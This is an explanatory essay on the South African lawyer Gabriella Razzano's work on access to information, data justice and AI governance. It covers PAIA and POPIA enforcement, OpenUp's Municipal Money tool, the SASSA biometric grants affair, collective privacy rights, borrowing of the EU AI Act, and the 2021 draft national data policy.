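# Gabriella Razzano on data justice and AI governance in Africa

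## From access to information to civic technology

Gabriella Razzano is a South African lawyer and researcher who works on how African states collect, share and use data. She heads OpenUp, a civic technology organisation in Cape Town that builds websites and software to help people deal with government. Her main subject is data governance, the rules and institutions that decide who controls, uses, shares and protects data. She also works on data justice, the aim of spreading the benefits and harms of data fairly across a society, which takes more than protecting each person's privacy. She has worked on three South African cases that involve both: the biometric data of social grant recipients, the government's 2021 draft data policy, and the use of algorithms in public administration.

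She came to all three from the older field of access to information, the legal right to obtain records that the state holds. In South Africa, this right also covers records that private bodies hold, when someone needs them to protect a right.

### Career

Razzano earned a BA in law and sociology and then an LLB at the University of Cape Town, according to Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity's *Gabriella Razzano*. She then clerked for Justice Yacoob at the Constitutional Court. By 2013 she was head of legal research at the Open Democracy Advice Centre (ODAC), a law centre that opened in 2001 to help people use and enforce the access-to-information law. She was also ODAC's executive director, according to WISER's *Gabriella Razzano*.

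She began working in technology while still doing legal work. Open Government Partnership's *Gabriella Razzano* lists her as a founding director of Code for South Africa, which became OpenUp, while she was still ODAC's head of research. According to SAIIA's *Gabriella Razzano*, she ran strategy and policy there and legal research at ODAC. She was later a senior research fellow at Research ICT Africa, where she worked on data governance, digital identity and privacy. According to Civic Tech Africa's *Gabriella Razzano*, she now combines her post at OpenUp with a doctoral fellowship in the Trust Programme at WISER, a research institute of the University of the Witwatersrand. Her published biographies don't date most of these posts. The firm dates come from a 2013 profile that places her at ODAC and a 2016 report she wrote there.

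### How a request for records works

Section 32 of the Constitution gives everyone a right of access to any information held by the state, and to information held by another person where it is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights". Calland (2017), in *Access to Information and Constitutional Accountability*, calls this the first constitutional right anywhere to cover privately held information. He traces the idea to the governing African National Congress and its trade union and communist allies, who wanted the new order to regulate private as well as public power. Parliament gave effect to the right in the Promotion of Access to Information Act 2 of 2000 (PAIA).

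*Access to Information in the Climate, Energy and Environmental Space* (Nkamisa, Dladla and Scher, 2025), a submission for a coalition of civil society organisations, sets out the procedure. A requester applies to the information officer of the body that holds the record. If that body is public, the requester's motives are irrelevant and disclosure is the default. The officer has 30 days to answer, or longer if the Act allows an extension or the officer must first notify a third party. A refusal must be in writing and give adequate reasons, including the section of the Act that the officer relies on. Silence past the deadline counts as a refusal. A requester who is refused can appeal within the public body, then complain to the Information Regulator, which oversees the Act, and finally apply to court, where the holder of the record must justify the refusal.

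The grounds for refusal include other people's personal information, commercial secrets, information given in confidence and state security. Under a public-interest override, the holder must release even a protected record if it would reveal a serious breach of the law or a serious risk to safety or the environment, and if the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the harm. Calland points out that the Act does not cover Cabinet records.

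Someone requesting a record from a private body must first show that it is necessary to exercise or protect a right. In the leading case, an environmental group called the Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance asked the steel company ArcelorMittal for its "Environmental Master Plan", which contained pollution levels at its Vanderbijlpark plant. ArcelorMittal replied that the group had identified no specific right and that the documents were out of date and scientifically flawed. The Supreme Court of Appeal ordered disclosure, accepting that the constitutional right to a healthy environment, together with three environmental statutes, met the test.

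This law is strong on paper, but officials often ignore it. Open Democracy Advice Centre's *ODAC PAIA Users* cites figures from a network of civil society organisations showing that, in the 2012 reporting period, 16% of requests led to the release of the information and 54% got no answer. Those requests may well have been harder than average, since activists tend to ask for information that officials would rather withhold. But the official compliance figures are poor too. In 2024, according to allAfrica's *Only 20% of municipalities met their obligations to report*, only two of the country's ten legislatures had filed their required annual PAIA reports. By September 2026, the law firm Michalsons reports, 91 of 257 municipalities had filed theirs, about 35%. These figures show how many public bodies fail even to file a report, but they show little about how requesters fare, since an institution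 that files one may still refuse every request.

Delay can defeat a request for information as surely as refusal. In February 2023 an employee of the Department of Public Service and Administration asked for an internal legal opinion on his cellphone allowance, which the department had cut and then withheld. He wanted the opinion for a grievance, but the department claimed legal privilege. Moyo (2026), in *InfoReg calls out DPSA in cellphone allowance dispute*, reports that the Information Regulator ordered disclosure because the department had already told him the substance of the advice. The order came on 16 November 2026, three years and nine months after the request. Larger requests also face delays. In October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Morero Vows Transparency, but Joburg Withholds Release of R4bn Misconduct Records* (2026), Johannesburg admitted that it had missed the legal deadline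 on a request for records of alleged financial wrongdoing, days after its mayor had promised to hide nothing.

Even so, the Act has had large effects when used by people with time and lawyers. The *Mail & Guardian* newspaper used it to obtain documents on public spending at President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla, and broke the story in December 2009. In 2016 the Constitutional Court held that Zuma had violated the Constitution by refusing to repay part of the money. Calland, who founded ODAC and is therefore not a neutral observer of the law, says that poorer communities cannot use PAIA without expert help from organisations like ODAC.

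### One regulator for access and privacy

PAIA's weakest point was enforcement. A 1996 draft bill had provided for an independent commission and a specialist information court, but Calland recounts that by 1998 the cabinet had chosen to drop both. This left the Human Rights Commission in charge of oversight, while requesters had to rely on the High Court, which is slow and expensive. Alison Tilley, a former director of ODAC, told Calland that campaigners got a regulator back on the agenda only through privacy legislation, which South Africa took up in connection with the 2010 football World Cup because of European data protection law.

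That legislation became the Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA). It sets conditions that public and private bodies must meet when they process personal information. They need a lawful ground, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest, and must keep the data secure. POPIA also created the Information Regulator to oversee both laws. The Regulator's first members took office in December 2016, and it has had the power to enforce POPIA since 1 July 2021.

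There is also a practical case for having one body oversee both access to information and privacy, because a single record can involve both rights. Nkamisa and colleagues describe a request by two organisations, Just Share and amaBhungane, for records of the environment department's meetings with four private entities. The department released most of them but withheld the records of two meetings, citing POPIA, and told the requesters to get the third party's consent themselves. The requesters objected that PAIA already had a procedure for notifying third parties, and the department gave way. If separate bodies had enforced the two laws, the privacy regulator might have had little reason to challenge the department's reading of POPIA, and the access regulator would have had no authority over it.

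The Regulator can enforce POPIA more easily than PAIA, though. Someone who defies an enforcement notice under POPIA faces a fine. Under PAIA, Michalsons explains, the Regulator may have to pursue criminal proceedings against the information officer, and it has asked Parliament for the power to release records itself in some circumstances. Mzekandaba (2026), in *POPIA grace period limits regulator’s fines*, reports that public bodies have gone to court over the Regulator's seven-figure fines, though the electoral commission and a laboratory company have each paid R100,000.

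The Regulator also has limited funds and is not yet fully separate from the government it polices. The Information Regulator's *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) cites a budget of R110.8 million for 2024/25, including R81.5 million for pay, and reports that staff leave for better-paid private-sector jobs once they are trained. It also lists delays in its separation from the justice department as a threat to the Regulator's independence.

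### Drafting a model law, and a problem the law did not reach

Razzano's contribution to this field began at the regional level. Mackay reports in *Gabriella Razzano* that she was a member of the original drafting team for the African Union's Model Law on Access to Information. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted it in February 2013. A model law is a template and binds nobody until a national parliament enacts something like it. This one follows South Africa in extending the right of access to records held by private bodies, where a record may help someone exercise or protect a right. It also requires public bodies to publish certain information without waiting for a request, and it calls for an independent oversight body, which South Africa did not yet have in operation. Because a team wrote the law, no single provision can be attributed to her. She later contributed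 to the African Union Data Policy Framework.

*Connecting the Dots* (Razzano, 2016) is a report for ODAC on South Africa's part in the Open Government Partnership, an international initiative on transparency and citizen participation. Razzano sees the partnership as a real opportunity to open up government data, but South Africa's existing projects suggested to her that coordination between departments was not a priority. She argues that coordination is too difficult to arise as a by-product of other reforms, so government has to make it a goal in its own right and design specific interventions for it. She divides these into changes to institutions and measures aimed at individual officials, and uses Canada as an international comparison.

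One of the requests that Nkamisa and colleagues list shows what she had in mind. A statutory right to records is of little use if a department cannot get them from its own offices. In December 2022 the Centre for Environmental Rights asked the mineral resources department for records on mining in the Mabola Protected Environment. Two months later the department conceded that it had missed its 30-day deadline and said it was still liaising with its regional office in Mpumalanga. By mid-2025 the Centre had still not received the records.

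Poor coordination does not explain every failure. Tilley told Calland that campaigners had at first given officials the benefit of the doubt but had come to see "deliberate obstruction and a refusal to implement this law". If she is right, better links between departments would help willing officials but would not change the behaviour of unwilling ones. Both explanations probably hold, for different institutions, so penalties are needed for those that refuse to comply, as well as better systems for those that are willing. Razzano's report is about the willing institutions.

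By the time she became an Atlantic Fellow, in an inequality programme based at the London School of Economics, her concern had widened. In her statement for the programme, she argues that debate about equality and the internet has stopped too early, at equal access. Inequalities in the physical world carry over online and influence "who speaks, when, and how often", so people with internet access may still be unable to take part. The argument also applies to a right to records that few people can use without help.

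### OpenUp and the gap between publishing and understanding

OpenUp grew out of the Open Data and Democracy Initiative, which started in 2011 and ran a hackathon called Coding for Democracy. In OpenUp's *Innovator Q&A*, Adi Eyal, then its director, recalls that nobody made a career of it and it fizzled out. Code for South Africa followed. In *Open Letter from Director, Adi Eyal*, Eyal announced that the organisation was changing its name to OpenUp because code was only one of its tools. The European Commission's *Open Source Policy South Africa* (2021) confirms that Code for South Africa and OpenUp are the same organisation.

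Eyal distinguished Code for South Africa's approach from the right to information. Under PAIA, a person asks for a record, whereas Code for South Africa worked with data that government releases without a request, and concentrated on whether anyone could use it. "Transparency by itself is completely useless," he said, because people who learn of a problem but have no means of acting on it are merely frustrated. The organisation's formula was therefore "inform, empower, activate". Informing means providing open data, and empowering means making action easier, for instance with template letters for residents who want a say in a budget. Eyal admitted that the organisation was still experimenting with how to activate people. These are Eyal's views from his time as director, though they are consistent with Razzano's point about participation.

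Funding came from donors and consulting. Staff worked in two-week sprints, and consulting clients got a fixed budget with a variable scope, so the team could change a project as it learned what was useful. With the Black Sash, a human rights organisation, the team showed that communities without smartphones or apps could still use data in their advocacy.

Municipal Money, which the National Treasury launched in 2016, is an example of this method. Municipalities submit their financial data to the Treasury, which stores them in a database that anyone may view, download and re-use. Most residents need help with these figures because understanding them requires knowledge of public accounts. National Treasury's *Treasury launches open local government financial data portal* describes a site for people with no financial background, which the Treasury developed with Code for South Africa after meeting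 civil society organisations in three cities. The site turns the accounts into indicators and explains them. For example, cash coverage compares a municipality's cash with its monthly running costs. A town with R30 million in cash and costs of R15 million a month could pay its bills for two months. Residents can compare their town with others and check the indicators against the raw data.

According to OpenUp's *How is your municipality managing your money?*, South Africa created 29 municipalities and abolished 40 in 2016, so even listing them took work. The tool had to handle new municipalities with no earlier data and old ones whose data would stop. It can show only what municipalities submit, so someone who wants the contract behind a suspicious total may still have to file a PAIA request.

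It is unknown whether any of this changed what people do. Neither OpenUp nor the Treasury appears to have published an evaluation showing that residents used Municipal Money to challenge a budget, or that officials spent differently because residents could see the figures. At an outreach event covered by the Mail & Guardian, a Treasury official expressed hope that such information would equip citizens to take part in municipal planning and budgeting. Eyal said he really cared about whether the organisation had "made a change in the world". The Nkandla documents can be traced from a request, to a newspaper, to a public scandal, but nothing comparable is on record for Municipal Money. Comparing the number of residents' submissions on municipal budgets before and after 2016 would be a first step towards measuring its effect.

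## Biometric social grants and the limits of imported privacy rules

Residents can choose whether to use Municipal Money to examine the state's accounts, but they have much less choice about giving the state their own information when they apply for a social grant. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) pays grants to older people, people with disabilities and the caregivers of children, among others. From 2012, anyone who wanted a grant had to give their fingerprints to SASSA's private contractor. Razzano uses the case to argue that privacy rules designed for consumers fail people in this position.

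### The contract and the deductions

On 3 February 2012 SASSA signed a five-year contract with Cash Paymaster Services (CPS), a subsidiary of the payments company Net1, to pay the grants. The Department of Social Development had collected biometric data for grants since the 1990s, but CPS quickly built a national register, and people who did not register got no grant. By the end of the first year CPS had registered 19 million people, with their fingerprints, photographs and signatures. That figure comes from an account by STIAS, a research institute in Stellenbosch, of work by the researcher Vally, who spent a year observing the system in Bushbuckridge, Mpumalanga.

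According to TechCentral, Net1 told investors in 2012 that the grants infrastructure would give it access to "a critical mass" of beneficiaries, to whom it could sell financial products at little extra cost. Its subsidiary Moneyline made loans, EasyPay sold prepaid electricity and airtime, and Umoya Manje offered airtime on credit. The journalist Thamm reported that Moneyline often lent without proof of income, on condition that the borrower open an EasyPay Everywhere account and use its card instead of the SASSA card. The borrower's grant was then paid into an account run by the lender's own group.

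The Black Sash and its partners collected documents from thousands of recipients about unauthorised deductions from their grants. South African law forbids using a grant as collateral and allows only one deduction, of up to 10%, for funeral insurance. GroundUp's *Spotlight on social grants* reports that Bathabile Dlamini, then minister of social development, set up a task team and afterwards acknowledged that deductions had risen "significantly" since CPS's appointment. CPS's contract required it to keep recipients' information confidential, but Dlamini said sellers of credit, airtime and electricity appeared to have used recipients' identity numbers, bank and contact details, and biometric data.

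Net1 denied this, and its representative told the Mail & Guardian, "We do not use any data we have collected for Sassa." The reporter then visited a Moneyline branch in Athlone, Cape Town, and found it three minutes' walk from a SASSA office, with a long queue outside. A lender could find grant recipients in that queue without a database, so the deductions alone don't prove that anyone misused the register. The deductions were also not all clearly unlawful, since the Mail & Guardian reports a high court ruling that CPS could go on deducting money for airtime, loans and electricity. The complaints about deductions are extensive, but a fact sheet by the research institute IEJ (2025) still describes the misuse of data as an accusation.

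The Constitutional Court had found the award of the contract invalid in 2013 but kept the contract in force so that payments would not stop. In early 2017 SASSA admitted that it could not take over by the 31 March deadline, and the Black Sash asked the Court to protect both the payments and the data. In *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others* (2017), the Court extended the contract for a year and added two conditions on data. SASSA and CPS could use personal data only to pay grants or for another purpose the minister had approved under the Social Assistance Act. And nobody could invite recipients to "opt in" to sharing confidential information for marketing, which an ordinary consent rule would allow. According to an opinion piece, Daily Maverick's *Sassa Grants* (2017), CPS had been automatically opting recipients in to its partners' marketing.

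In its court papers, the Black Sash (2017) had also asked that CPS and its affiliates give the data to SASSA when the contract ended and keep none of it, except where a recipient still had a contract with one of them. The Court's order contains no such term, though it left the existing contract's terms in force. The exception would have been a large one, since recipients with a current Moneyline loan or an EasyPay account would have stayed in the group's records.

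SASSA moved payments away from CPS during 2018. That March it paid about 2.4 million people directly into their own bank accounts, according to its *South African Social Security Agency on insourcing grant payments* (2018). In *South African Social Security Agency and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2018), the Constitutional Court of South Africa gave CPS another six months to serve recipients who collected cash, and repeated the conditions on data. The state-owned Post Office took over from CPS.

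Private firms soon returned after the contractor was replaced, however, and attempts to profit from grant recipients' money and data continued. During the Covid-19 pandemic, STIAS notes, public-private partnerships provided digital registration and identification for tens of millions of people. In 2025, according to the IEJ, deductions reportedly rose for insurance and funeral policies that recipients deny taking out, and websites imitated SASSA's to collect and sell personal information.

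### How many people could not refuse

Razzano writes that 45.2% of households "depend on" grants and that over 17 million people rely on them. The figures are sound, but "depend" is too strong. In Statistics South Africa's *General Household Survey, 2018*, grants were a source of income for 45.2% of households but the main source for only 19.9%.

The 17 million figure is close to SASSA's count of grants, which was 17.5 million in 2017/18 and 17.8 million the year after. The household survey found that 31% of individuals benefited from a grant, or about 17.9 million people in a population of 57.7 million. Most of them were children. Child support grants made up 12.5 million of the 17.8 million grants, and one adult may collect several, so considerably fewer than 17 million people had to decide whether to register.

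This matters because Razzano's argument is about people who cannot refuse. A household that lives mainly on a grant has no practical way to refuse, while one that also has a salary could do so but would lose the grant. Grants were the main income for about a fifth of households in 2018. Erasmus, in *How grants sustain half of SA households*, reports that in 2025, after the government had introduced a new grant during the pandemic, grants reached 50.6% of households and were the main income for 24.4%.

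### The privacy paradox

Razzano's *Understanding the Theory of Collective Rights* (2021) is a concept note for Research ICT Africa. Its pages are dated February 2020, but it cites an article from November 2020, so the 2021 date in the publisher's suggested citation is more likely to be right.

She starts from the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value privacy but give away their data for very little. Some researchers conclude that behaviour reveals what people really want, so they must place a low value on privacy. Others conclude that people do value it but act irrationally.

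In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that there is no paradox, because a decision about one piece of data cannot reveal someone's attitude to privacy as a whole. A shopper who gives a supermarket a phone number in return for a discount has not agreed to let anyone listen to their calls. People who share data also keep many legal protections, so they have not traded their privacy away. They often fail to protect their privacy because managing it is an endless task that becomes impossible as more organisations hold their data. Solove would therefore regulate how organisations use, keep and transfer data, instead of giving individuals more choices to manage.

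Razzano accepts this and adds her own objection, that the paradox assumes an exchange between parties who are free to refuse. Calling a disclosure irrational makes sense only if the person had a viable alternative. A grant recipient has none, and does not bargain with SASSA as an equal.

Her point goes further than the usual complaint that people lack information. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment and traces people's apparently inconsistent privacy behaviour to structural uncertainty about risk. If uncertainty were the only problem, a shopper who learned the true risk could act on it. But a grant recipient who had read all of Net1's statements to investors would still have had to give a fingerprint to get the grant. This is the note's strongest argument against notice and consent, the model in which an organisation tells people how it will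 use their data and they agree to it.

Razzano anticipates the objection that the paradox concerns only consumers, and answers that consumer thinking has shaped data protection law, which also applies to the state. She asserts this link without tracing it through any statute, and South Africa is an awkward example because POPIA accepts grounds other than consent. The grants affair was also a failure of enforcement. CPS had a contractual duty of confidentiality from the start, and the Information Regulator could not enforce POPIA until almost three years after CPS's last extension ended. The case supports Razzano's claim that consent could not protect recipients, but it is weaker evidence that a consumer's idea of privacy caused the harm.

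Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, accepts that consent is often not meaningful but warns that paternalistic rules deny people's freedom to choose even more directly. The Constitutional Court's ban on opt-in invitations is such a rule, though the loss of freedom seems small because a recipient who wants a loan can still ask a lender for one in person.

### Visibility, capabilities and ubuntu

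Razzano does not want the state to stop collecting this data. Apartheid governments excluded most South Africans, and a lack of identity documents has long been a main barrier to getting a grant. Someone who readily hands over fingerprints may be sensibly choosing to become visible to a state that used to ignore them, and a researcher who sees only indifference to privacy would misread that choice. She adds that South African law protects identity as well as secrecy, so a false record can violate a person's rights even if nobody leaks it.

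The same register can also help the state or a company to classify and control people. Razzano acknowledges that visibility can be useful or harmful but offers no test for telling which. The Constitutional Court's limit on the purposes for which recipients' data may be used comes close to such a test, because it lets SASSA use the data to pay grants but does not let lenders use it to find customers.

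Razzano uses the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach to explain why a formal right to refuse is not enough. On this approach, a right means little to someone who lacks the means to use it, including money, other resources and access to a court. She notes Sen's caution that capabilities and human rights complement each other but are not the same. For a grant recipient, objecting to a deduction may take airtime, a taxi fare and some confidence in dealing with officials. Razzano cites a survey in which fewer than 20% of South African internet users reported using online government services. The capabilities approach therefore requires checking whether a recipient could have refused as well as whether they agreed.

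Finally, Razzano considers groups. She quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares data privacy to clean air or safe drinking water, which millions of separate individual choices cannot protect. Suppose a lender has the payment records of a thousand grant recipients in one town and finds that people who collect three child grants tend to borrow every January. It can then aim its January advertising at everyone in the town with three child grants, including those who never gave it any data, so refusing to share their own records would not protect them. Razzano's own example is the registration of refugees and migrants, who are especially vulnerable as a group.

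This leads her to ubuntu, the African idea that people are human through other people. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 contains no right to privacy, and the usual explanation is that its drafters thought privacy too individualistic for communal societies. Drawing on the writer Mhlambi, Razzano argues that if relationships make a person who they are, privacy has a value beyond the individual's dignity, and ubuntu is a reason to adapt the right rather than omit it.

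Under collective data rights, whoever speaks for the group may harm its members. In *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse*, Lubin (2023) urges caution about these rights, partly because of how they interact with state sovereignty, but does not reject them. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard quotes Lubin's warning about "unjust collectivities", to which collective digital rights are particularly susceptible. A woman who wants to keep her grant secret from her husband's family could be worse off if a local leader held her data rights for the community. Razzano does not explain who would represent a group or how a member could object.

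### Would a data trust help?

Razzano proposes better access to recourse, for instance through data protection authorities, and wants policymakers to explore collective mechanisms such as data trusts. In a data trust, a trustee manages a group's data rights and owes its members undivided loyalty. She mentions the idea only briefly and does not say how a trust would be designed, so it is unclear whether one would help grant recipients.

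A data trust would give grant recipients almost no power over biometric registration itself. A trade union can threaten to strike because the employer would lose production. But if recipients withheld their fingerprints on a trustee's instructions, they would lose their income and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) would save money.

A trust could do more about what happens to the data afterwards. Someone who loses R50 a month to airtime deductions has little reason to hire a lawyer, but 100,000 such people together lose R5 million a month. A trustee could act for all of them by demanding to know who had used their records, objecting to marketing and going to court.

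But the Black Sash did much of this without a trust. It collected complaints, went directly to the Constitutional Court in the public interest and won limits on the use of the data. A trust would add a legal duty of loyalty to recipients, and perhaps a more permanent presence, but it would not give them new rights. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, compares data trusts with data cooperatives, data unions and decentralised autonomous organisations, and finds that all four build on individual data rights. If those rights are weak, or a regulator does not enforce them, the trustee can do little for recipients. The trustee's independence would also be in doubt if SASSA chose and paid the trustee. The legal form may not be available everywhere. According to *Data Types, Data Doubts, Data Trusts*, American trust law does not allow general data trusts.

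Viljoen (2021) would go further and replace reliance on individual data rights with more democratic institutions for governing data. In the grants system, that could mean giving recipients seats on the body that writes the payment contract. This seems to address unequal bargaining power better than a trust would, because recipients would have a say while the terms were still being negotiated. A court or regulator would still need to hold the contractor to those terms.

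### Borrowing rules from Europe

Razzano's objection to imported ideas is specifically to privacy policy that starts from a consumer and leaves out African realities. No text of hers on the European Union's AI Act has turned up, so the arguments that follow are other people's, though they raise a similar concern.

The Act bans some uses of AI outright and sets requirements for others according to the danger they pose. Draft laws in Kenya and Ethiopia take the same risk-based approach. In a 2026 article for The Conversation, the technology law scholars Yilma and Mutung'u criticise this copying because the European approach, which they don't consider inherently bad, assumes mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and people who know their rights. Many African countries have already passed data protection laws without setting up a regulator or giving it enough money, and the same could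 happen with AI laws. Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to begin with how AI is used locally, who controls the data and who bears the harm. They would seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare until better laws exist.

They suggest that data protection laws may go unenforced because they fit local conditions poorly. There may be another explanation, since the limits on deductions from grants were South African rules for a South African programme, and by the minister's own account they were still contravened. A moratorium would also need enforcing, though a regulator with few staff may find it easier to check for a banned system than to assess whether a permitted one meets a long list of requirements.

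Local additions can also create problems. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes an Ethiopian AI Institute whose mandate includes developing and selling AI products as well as regulating private AI research and development, so it would be supervising its competitors.

In *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, Musoni and Mabika argue that Africa should set its own agenda and adapt whatever parts of European law are useful, and that the African Union and the EU should write a joint framework that includes ubuntu. They also complain that European companies in Africa have put EU data protection law ahead of domestic law, and that the EU postponed large parts of its own AI Act in November 2025, which raised doubts about how practical a model the Act is. But the African Union may not have a framework ready to contribute, since Yilma and Wodajo found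 that it adopted its 2024 AI strategy mainly as a negotiating position for talks at the United Nations.

The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of EU rules to become the world's standard because the EU market is so large. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) expects the AI Act to work more like one experiment among several, with regulators watching each other's results and copying selectively where conditions are similar. On this view, regulators don't have to choose between copying Europe wholesale and ignoring it.

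Musoni and Mabika recommend a European tool that would have suited the grants case well, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone deploys a high-risk system such as biometric identification. In 2012 an assessor could have asked how else CPS's parent company, Net1, expected to profit from its access to recipients, and Net1 was telling investors the answer that same year. SASSA would still have had to act on the finding. Its officials knew by April 2016 that it could not take over grant payments on time, but they did not tell the Constitutional Court until the end of February 2017.

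## South Africa's draft data policy: ownership or control

The Cash Paymaster Services case showed how much a private contractor could gain from handling records collected for the state. One possible response is state ownership of the data, and on 1 April 2021 the government proposed something close to this for far more than its own records. Under the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2021), "Data generated in South Africa shall be the property of South Africa", wherever the technology company was based. Razzano, then at Research ICT Africa, praised several of the draft's aims but thought ownership was the wrong way to pursue them.

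### What the department proposed

The department's main complaint was that foreign companies store most of the data that Africans generate, or own the local data centres that hold it. The department called data "the infrastructure for the digital economy" and "a tradable commodity", and repeated the slogan that data is the new oil.

Other clauses qualified the property claim. POPIA, the data protection law, would govern ownership and control of personal information, and the state would act as trustee of government data. Where private firms had paid to generate data from natural resources, they would co-own it with the government. Razzano does not quote this last clause in her critique. The draft had no rule for when these claims overlapped. For example, a mine's records of its workers' exposure to dust would have belonged to South Africa and also been subject to POPIA, and the mine might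 have claimed a share as co-owner.

The draft also proposed data localisation, which requires companies to store or process data inside the country. All data identified as "critical information infrastructure" would have to stay in South Africa. The draft defined that term to include every system, database and network fundamental to running the country, along with the people and buildings involved. Companies could send citizens' data abroad if they complied with POPIA, but they would have to keep a copy in South Africa for law enforcement. A small online shop using a foreign mailing service would therefore have had to pay for and secure a second copy of its customer data. This requirement was also hard to reconcile with the draft's principles of processing only the data needed and keeping it no longer than necessary.

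### Why ownership brings in little

In the policy brief *Missteps in the valuing of data*, Razzano starts her objection from the fact that data can be copied without loss. If one driver burns a litre of petrol, nobody else can use it, but a company that gives the state a copy of its sales records still has the records. Data therefore stays useful to whoever already holds a copy, even after someone else takes ownership of it.

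Razzano next argues that firms profit more from using data than from selling it. Suppose a delivery company could sell its trip records once for R100,000, or use them to plan shorter routes and save R1 on each of five million deliveries a year, a total of R5 million. If South Africa became the legal owner of the records but the company kept its copy and its route-planning software, the company would still save R5 million a year. Razzano concludes that ownership captures little of data's value, and that it matters more who controls access to the data and how people use it.

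Research ICT Africa's *What are the implications of South Africa's draft national data and cloud* (2021) reports that she made a related point at a webinar in May 2021. She said the draft treated data as infrastructure for production, when data is an input to production that itself needs infrastructure. She argued that this mistake led to solutions that "hinge on excludability through ownership". Excludability is the ability to keep others from using something. Torbjörn Fredriksson of the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD agreed that raw data has very little value until someone processes it.

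But an owner can also charge for the use of its property, so the state could have demanded a licence fee from the delivery company. To collect it, officials would have had to find out what data the company held, decide which of those data were generated in South Africa and put a price on their use. A tax on the company's profits would raise money without these steps.

The harder objection is that firms often gain by excluding others from their data. A shop that gives a rival its customer list still has the list but loses an advantage. The draft quoted a Competition Commission warning that accumulated data can give a company lasting market power. Data may therefore do the public most good when it is shared, even though each company does best by keeping its own data to itself. This supports Razzano's emphasis on control, but companies will not share data merely because a government stops claiming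 to own it.

### Who owns a list of donors?

Razzano also doubted that the property claim made legal sense. Research ICT Africa's *Public interest submission to DCDT on SA's Proposed National Data and Cloud*, which she wrote with colleagues, went to the department in June 2021. It calls the idea that data can be legally owned "questionable". The nearest thing to data ownership in South African law is copyright, which can protect a database as a compilation but does not give anyone ownership of the facts in it.

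Her example is the Philanthropic Collection case. A charity had helped to build a database of donors and depended on it for donations, but it lost the dispute because it did not hold the copyright. Ownership rules can work against the people and organisations that data comes from.

The draft would have made such a dispute more complicated. The donor list was presumably generated in South Africa, so the country would also have had a claim to it. The donors would have kept their rights over their personal information under POPIA, and the copyright holder would have relied on copyright law. The department admitted it was unclear how intellectual property rights would apply to data generated through intellectual work, and left the problem to a later framework. Jonathan Klaaren, a law professor on the webinar panel, also warned that data ownership conflicted with existing intellectual property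 legislation.

Ownership would have protected the charity if it had secured the copyright by contract at the start, so the case doesn't show that ownership always fails contributors. But someone whose data sits in hundreds of databases can't negotiate such contracts the way a charity can with one supplier.

### Portability, specific rights and taxation

Razzano would replace the general claim of ownership with narrower tools. The first is data portability, which lets people take the data an organisation holds about them, in machine-readable form, and use it elsewhere. A driver who has earned five years of good ratings on one taxi app could take them to a competitor instead of starting again. This would work only if the apps were interoperable, meaning their systems could exchange data and interpret it in the same way.

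She also favours specific rights over data. POPIA already gives people rights to see and correct their records, and these don't depend on deciding who owns the database. However, it contains no general right to portability, so the driver could ask to see the ratings but could not insist on moving them in a usable form.

Razzano proposes taxation as the way for the state to raise revenue. The department had recognised that digital companies can earn money in a country where they have no office and pay little tax there. But a local copy of a company's data would not show how much profit the company had made from it. The tax authority would need the company's accounts and a rule for deciding how much of the profit South Africa could tax.

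The draft already contained some of this. It defined portability as a right, called for a regulatory framework on portability and interoperability, and noted that work on digital taxation was under way. Razzano's disagreement with the department was therefore partly about priorities. The draft covered portability in its chapter on competition, while its chapter on cross-border data relied on ownership and localisation.

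Portability has limits too. The driver can move the ratings, but probably not the demand forecasts the app has built from thousands of drivers' trips. The driver also needs a worthwhile alternative. If most passengers use one app, a driver with portable ratings may still be unable to earn a living elsewhere.

### A larger role for the state

Razzano traces the ownership claim to state centralism, a preference for solving problems by giving the national government more control. In the draft, the department proposed to merge the networks of state-owned companies into a State Digital Infrastructure Company and to build a state centre for high-performance computing and data processing. The centre would hold government data under security measures defined by the Minister of State Security. The department argued that the economic importance of data "compels the South African Government to play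 a more central role" in collecting, distributing and analysing it.

The department also wanted to review the existing regulators "with a view to establishing a single data regulator", which would report to the communications minister. The Internet Service Providers' Association objected in its *Submissions on the Proposed National Data and Cloud Policy* (2021) that South Africa already had a data regulator. That body, the Information Regulator, is accountable to Parliament. A regulator reporting to the minister would have had to police a department that was also building the state's data infrastructure.

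The minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, rejected this reading at a meeting with stakeholders on 18 June 2021, after more than 17,000 submissions had come in. She said the policy was meant to enable development, not to control how people used data, according to Engineering News' *Draft data, cloud policy not aimed at controlling data, says Ndabeni-Abrahams*. The draft did include open data, an advisory council with members from outside government, and data trusts for sharing public and private data.

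The department was also trying to solve a real problem. It described government data as scattered across separate systems, and Razzano had similarly complained in 2016 that coordination between departments was not a priority. But departments can share data through common standards without a single owner or building, so the fragmentation doesn't justify the property claim. It is a better argument for a shared state data centre, at least if departments can't afford to run their own secure systems.

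### The case for keeping data at home

Localisation is easier to defend than ownership, and Razzano's argument about copying does not refute the case for it. If control matters more than ownership, a government has good reason to care where the servers are. South African police can get a court order against a data centre in Johannesburg, but may wait months for help from a foreign government. A foreign supplier might also cut off a service that hospitals or the electricity grid need, because of a political dispute or a sanctions order. In a statement posted by Publicnow (2021), the ministry said it "unapologetically" insisted on localising data from critical information infrastructure to protect the country's security and sovereignty.

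State ownership is most plausible for data from natural resources. A company that drills for minerals spends a lot to produce information about a particular piece of ground, and exclusive access to that information can be very valuable. The state knows where the company drilled and can make a share of the data a condition of the permit. The draft's co-ownership clause would have suited this case much better than data such as the population's browsing history.

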